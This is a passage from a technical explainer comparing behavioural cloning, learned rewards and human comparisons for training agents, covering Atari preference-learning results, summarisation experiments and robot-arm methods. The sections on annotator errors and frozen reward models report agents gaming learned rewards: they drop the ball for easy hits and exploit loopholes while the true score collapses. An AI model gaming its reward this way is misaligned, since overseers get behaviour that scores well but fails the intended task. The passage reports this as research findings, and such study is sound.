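With α = 0.5, this is about 7.4. An accident that happens in 1% of the cloned policy's runs could happen in at most 7.4% of runs after training, however inaccurately the reward model scores it. A stronger penalty lowers this limit but also reduces how much the agent can improve.

### How the demonstrator's skill limits the agent

A perfect copy of someone who succeeds 70% of the time also succeeds 70% of the time. Copying can beat the demonstrator only by leaving out random mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the demonstrator has a 5% chance of slipping at each one, and any slip ruins the attempt. The demonstrator succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. A policy that always takes the demonstrator's most common action in each situation leaves out the slips and could succeed every time. But it still copies bad habits, such as a detour the demonstrator always takes,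 because those are the most common actions.

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove this limit if the reward measures only resemblance to the demonstrations. Suppose every demonstrator drives a lap in 60 seconds. A classifier that recognises their driving will give a lower reward to a 45-second lap, because nobody drove like that. Reinforcement learning can bring a poor copy up to the demonstrators' level, but this reward gives the agent no incentive to do better than they did.

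To outperform the demonstrators, the agent needs other information about what is better. People can compare its laps, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, or rank the demonstrations, as in T-REX. Lap times would also work. *SPLASH!* (2025) describes how a learned reward could also capture what the demonstrators were trying to do, and so lead to better behaviour than they managed. For this to work, the reward model must be able to represent the goal without also rewarding the flaws. For example, a model whose only input is whether a cup is in the rack can't reward the demonstrator's slow route to it. Training with a discount factor below 1 then favours a quicker route.

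### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested a combination of copying and reward learning on nine games. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each. The agent never saw the score, and training went as follows:

1. Train the policy to copy the demonstrations.
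2. Let it play, and cut 500 pairs of clips from the recordings. Each clip has 25 steps and lasts about 1.7 seconds.
3. Have an annotator choose the better clip in each pair or call it a tie. Discard pairs that the annotator can't compare.
4. In some runs, also pair each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations, and automatically label the demonstration as better. The 500 original pairs thus yield 1,000 more without extra work for the annotator.
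5. Train the reward model on all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Then train the policy on the demonstrations again, this time with the learned rewards.
6. Let the agent practise for 50 million steps. Keep collecting comparisons of its new clips, up to 6,300 more, and keep updating the reward model.

During practice, an extra loss pushed the estimated value of the demonstrator's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. The demonstrations therefore continued to influence the agent even if it had become better than the demonstrator.

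In most runs, a program took the annotator's place and preferred the clip with the higher game score. With 6,800 of these simulated comparisons, the average scores were:

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 |
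| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues report that the combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. Comparisons also make it possible to surpass the demonstrator, but they don't guarantee that the agent will come close. Ibarz and colleagues describe the agent's play as superhuman in Pong and Enduro. It also beat the demonstrator's average in Breakout, where results varied widely between runs. In the other six games, it scored at most about 70% of the demonstrator's average, and usually far less.

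The demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. The first three are hard to explore, so an agent that starts from random play may produce only clips in which nothing useful happens, and the annotator has little to compare. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to the demonstrations made the agent much worse than one trained by pure imitation, unless the researchers also used the automatic labels.

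#### Human time

At 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. Recording the demonstrations took much less time, from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Qbert. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They scored each game on a scale from random play to the best result in the study. The lowest score with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. In the games that depended on demonstrations, one recorded episode was often enough for a significant improvement.

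#### Harm from weak demonstrations

In Enduro, a racing game, the demonstrations made the agent worse because it could easily outplay the demonstrator. Phasing out the extra imitation loss improved the agent's performance there but hurt it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations.

In Breakout, good players knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The demonstrator never did this, and automatically labeling the demonstrator's clips as better than the agent's lowered the agent's score. A team that uses automatic labels should check whether the agent's clips have become better than the demonstrations.

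Human annotators could also mislead the agent. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points. The agent sometimes did better under the learned reward by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't reduce the game's score, and the agent became passive.

#### Reward hacking with a frozen reward model

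The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. Performance did not improve significantly in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse because they found loopholes in the learned reward, which rose while the game score collapsed.

When annotators continued to make comparisons during training, they could mark down reward hacking as it appeared, and the researchers saw none that persisted. A team planning to use this method should therefore spread its annotation budget over all of training.

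### Does learning a reward first add anything?

In the Atari experiments, the comparisons gave the agent information that the demonstrations lacked. It is less clear why a learned reward should help if both methods use the same data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data. Training the agent on that model's scores doesn't add any human judgements either.

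Under ideal conditions, they proved that the two routes lead to the same policy. Any policy π defines a reward, the log-probability of a whole trajectory, r(ξ) = ln π(ξ). Suppose a team fits a reward of this form to the data and then trains a new policy on it with an entropy bonus. The ideal result gives each trajectory a probability proportional to e^r:

$$\pi_{new}(\xi) \propto e^{\ln \pi(\xi)} = \pi(\xi)$$

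This is the policy the team could have fitted to the data directly.

They proved a related result for demonstrations, using a version of SPIN with a linear loss. Each update makes the demonstration more likely and the model's own answer less likely. But the average effect of the model's own answers is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla \ln \pi(y)] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

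because probabilities always add up to 1. On average, this version of SPIN therefore makes the same updates as ordinary fine-tuning.

In practice, learning a reward first did help. Swamy and colleagues trained language models to write summaries in two ways, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both. Training a reward model and using it to rank new summaries gave win rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher than training the policy directly on the comparisons.

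Their explanation is that a reward is often easier to learn than a policy. One of their examples is a maze with 100 squares. If the reward only has to identify the exit, there are 100 possible rewards. A policy has to choose one of four directions in every square, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies. Learning the reward first narrows the search to policies that are good for one of the 100 possible exits.

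Two tests of this explanation made judging a summary about as hard as writing one. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and the reward model raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the score depended on how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human summary. A judge needs to know that human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it down. The reward model gave no advantage in this test. Both results support the explanation, but the tests used comparisons of text, so the size of the benefit for robot demonstrations remains uncertain.

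#### The number of demonstrations

Other theoretical work supports both sides. Foster and colleagues showed that no method can improve on cloning in general without further assumptions about the policies. A simple reward is such an assumption, and *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) calculates what it is worth. If the demonstrator is deterministic but the environment is partly random, the numbers of demonstrations that guarantee an error of at most ε grow as

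$$\text{cloning: } \frac{\ln|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{learned reward with practice: } \frac{\ln N_R}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where |Π| is the number of possible policies and N_R the number of possible rewards. In a slippery version of the maze, ln|Π| is about 139 and ln N_R about 4.6. Leaving out constant factors, an error of 0.1 takes about 1,390 demonstrations for cloning and 460 with a learned reward. For an error of 0.01, the figures are 13,900 and 46,000, so cloning is now ahead. A simple reward therefore helps most when demonstrations are scarce and the team can accept moderate accuracy.

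Varied demonstrations also favour learning to judge over copying. If a question has many correct answers, a cloned policy has to learn how often the demonstrator gives each one, even though any of them would do. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that a policy can earn as much reward as such a demonstrator even when copying the demonstrator is impossible. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on choosing robot actions, uses a theory in which the shortfall from copying varied experts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations, compared with 1/n for a learned judge, so a hundred times as much data would cut the first shortfall to a tenth and the second to a hundredth.

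Reinforcement learning can add little once cloning has worked well. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a language model on 1,200 demonstrations of diagnosing failed AI training runs. Reinforcement learning then brought no detectable improvement on similar problems. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt, so the model probably had few better attempts to learn from. A robot that always misses a grasp in the same way would have the same problem.

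### Combinations for robots

Comparisons can make up for demonstrations that are hard to give. The method *DemPref*, from Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, assumes that the reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features, w · Φ(ξ). It starts by treating all weights w of limited size as equally likely. After a demonstration ξ_d, their probabilities become

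$$P(w \mid \xi_d) \propto e^{\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_d)}$$

If β is 1 and the demonstration earns 3 under one set of weights and 1 under another, the first set becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the second. The robot then chooses pairs of trajectories to compare that should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons gave as accurate a reward as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. But on the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

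Fifteen people then used a keyboard to control a real robot arm and taught it to reach a goal without hitting a block. With five demonstrations and no comparisons, the learned reward often put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in many cases the robot didn't reach toward the goal at all. Participants significantly preferred the robot trained with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They didn't find this method easier, partly because the software took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

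*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) proves that the most efficient order is to collect demonstrations first and then let the robot choose comparisons. The demonstrations give a rough idea of the goal, which the robot can use to choose comparisons that clarify the remaining details.

Mehta and Losey's method does not need known features, and it also learns from corrections. In their simulations, a reward learned from six demonstrations alone did worse than behavioural cloning, so the method's advantage came from combining different kinds of feedback. In a test with 15 people, who gave six inputs per method, it significantly outperformed cloning on only one of three tasks, in which the robot had to keep away from the person. It beat a version of the Atari method on all three, but six inputs are very few for a method that learned from thousands of comparisons in its original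 experiments. Teaching the robot took about ten minutes with their method or with cloning, and more than 15 minutes with the Atari method, which needed reinforcement learning.

#### Practice without further human feedback

SAILOR needs only the demonstrations and a simulator. Jain and colleagues first clone a policy and let it practise. They use its attempts and the demonstrations to train a *world model*, which predicts what an action will lead to, and a reward model that scores how much a situation resembles the demonstrations. The robot then chooses each action as follows:

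1. The cloned policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. The planner generates 256 slightly changed versions of this plan.
3. The world model predicts the result of each version, and the reward model scores it. A further network estimates the reward after the eight actions.
4. The planner makes new versions based on the best ones, for six rounds in total.
5. The robot carries out the first action and plans again.

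From time to time, the researchers also train the cloned policy to copy the planner's choices, so that it makes fewer mistakes in the first place.

On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, each tested with several dataset sizes, SAILOR consistently outperformed diffusion policies cloned from the same demonstrations. The gains were largest when demonstrations were few. In a further test, the cloned policies had five to ten times as many demonstrations, up to 200, but they improved little after about 100 and still didn't match SAILOR.

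The planner also seemed robust to flaws in the reward model. A larger search has more chances to find such a flaw, but giving the planner eight times as many versions to choose from did not lower the success rate. The reward still measures only resemblance to the expert, however. The experiments show that practice can bring a robot closer to the demonstrator's level with less human effort, but not that the robot can exceed that level.

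#### Reinforcement learning on an existing policy

A simpler approach is to fine-tune the cloned policy directly with reinforcement learning, without a world model. Jain and colleagues tried this with the same kind of learned reward, but the resulting policies did not match SAILOR even with five times as much practice.

A learned reward can favour some kinds of failure as well as success, so if a sensor or simulator can reliably detect success, a team should use its signal as the reward instead.

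Reinforcement learning may also preserve earlier skills better than more cloning, as Shenfeld and colleagues found with a robot policy.

### A decision procedure

A team can make most of the choice by comparing the cloned policy with the demonstrator and with the needs of the job:

1. Clone the demonstrations and measure the policy's success rate under safe conditions. Measure the demonstrator's success rate on the same task, including failed attempts.
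2. If the policy is good enough for the job, stop.
3. If the demonstrator is good enough but the policy isn't, look at where it fails. Collect corrections for those situations. If practice is safe, reinforcement learning with a reward for resembling the demonstrations is another option.
4. If the demonstrator isn't good enough either, find a better one or add information about what better behaviour looks like. An automatic success signal is the first choice, followed by comparisons or rankings.
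5. Before starting reinforcement learning, check that the policy sometimes succeeds and that the reward model gives its failures low scores. Plan to collect new labels until training ends.

#### A robot arm that must not fail during practice

Suppose a robot arm has to load glass vials of patients' blood into a machine, and the laboratory requires a 99% success rate. The operator who gives the demonstrations succeeds in 99.5% of attempts, but the cloned policy succeeds in only 90% in a test with empty plastic vials. Since the operator already meets the requirement, the team needs a policy that copies the operator more accurately.

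Because the robot can't be allowed to learn by trial and error on real samples, a person watches it handle plastic vials, takes over when it is about to make a mistake, and adds the correction to the training data. The team then runs a fresh test of the final policy. If it places 300 vials in a row without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, since a policy that failed 1% of the time would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The test vials should be as heavy and slippery as the real ones, or the result may not apply to real samples.

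A reward model could still be useful here without any practice. The team could use it to pick out doubtful attempts for a person to review. They could also follow Mehta and Losey and compute a path with a high learned reward. An engineer could then inspect the path before the arm moves.

#### A simulated game with a mediocre demonstrator

Suppose the task is a racing game, the demonstrator usually finishes in the middle of the field, and the team wants an agent that wins. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would also usually finish in the middle. Crashes do no damage in a simulator, so the agent can practise as much as the available computing time allows.

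If the software can read the finishing position, the team should use that as the reward. If it can't, people can compare clips of the agent's driving. The smallest labelling schedule in the Atari experiments had 1,133 comparisons, which would take about an hour and a half. The agent can start from the cloned policy, but as the agent improves, the team should phase out the imitation loss and stop labelling the demonstrator's clips as better by default.

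The team should also train a second agent on comparisons alone, which worked better in Enduro. If the second agent wins more races, the team can drop the demonstrations. If it never gets around the first corner, the demonstrations are still worth keeping for the start of training.
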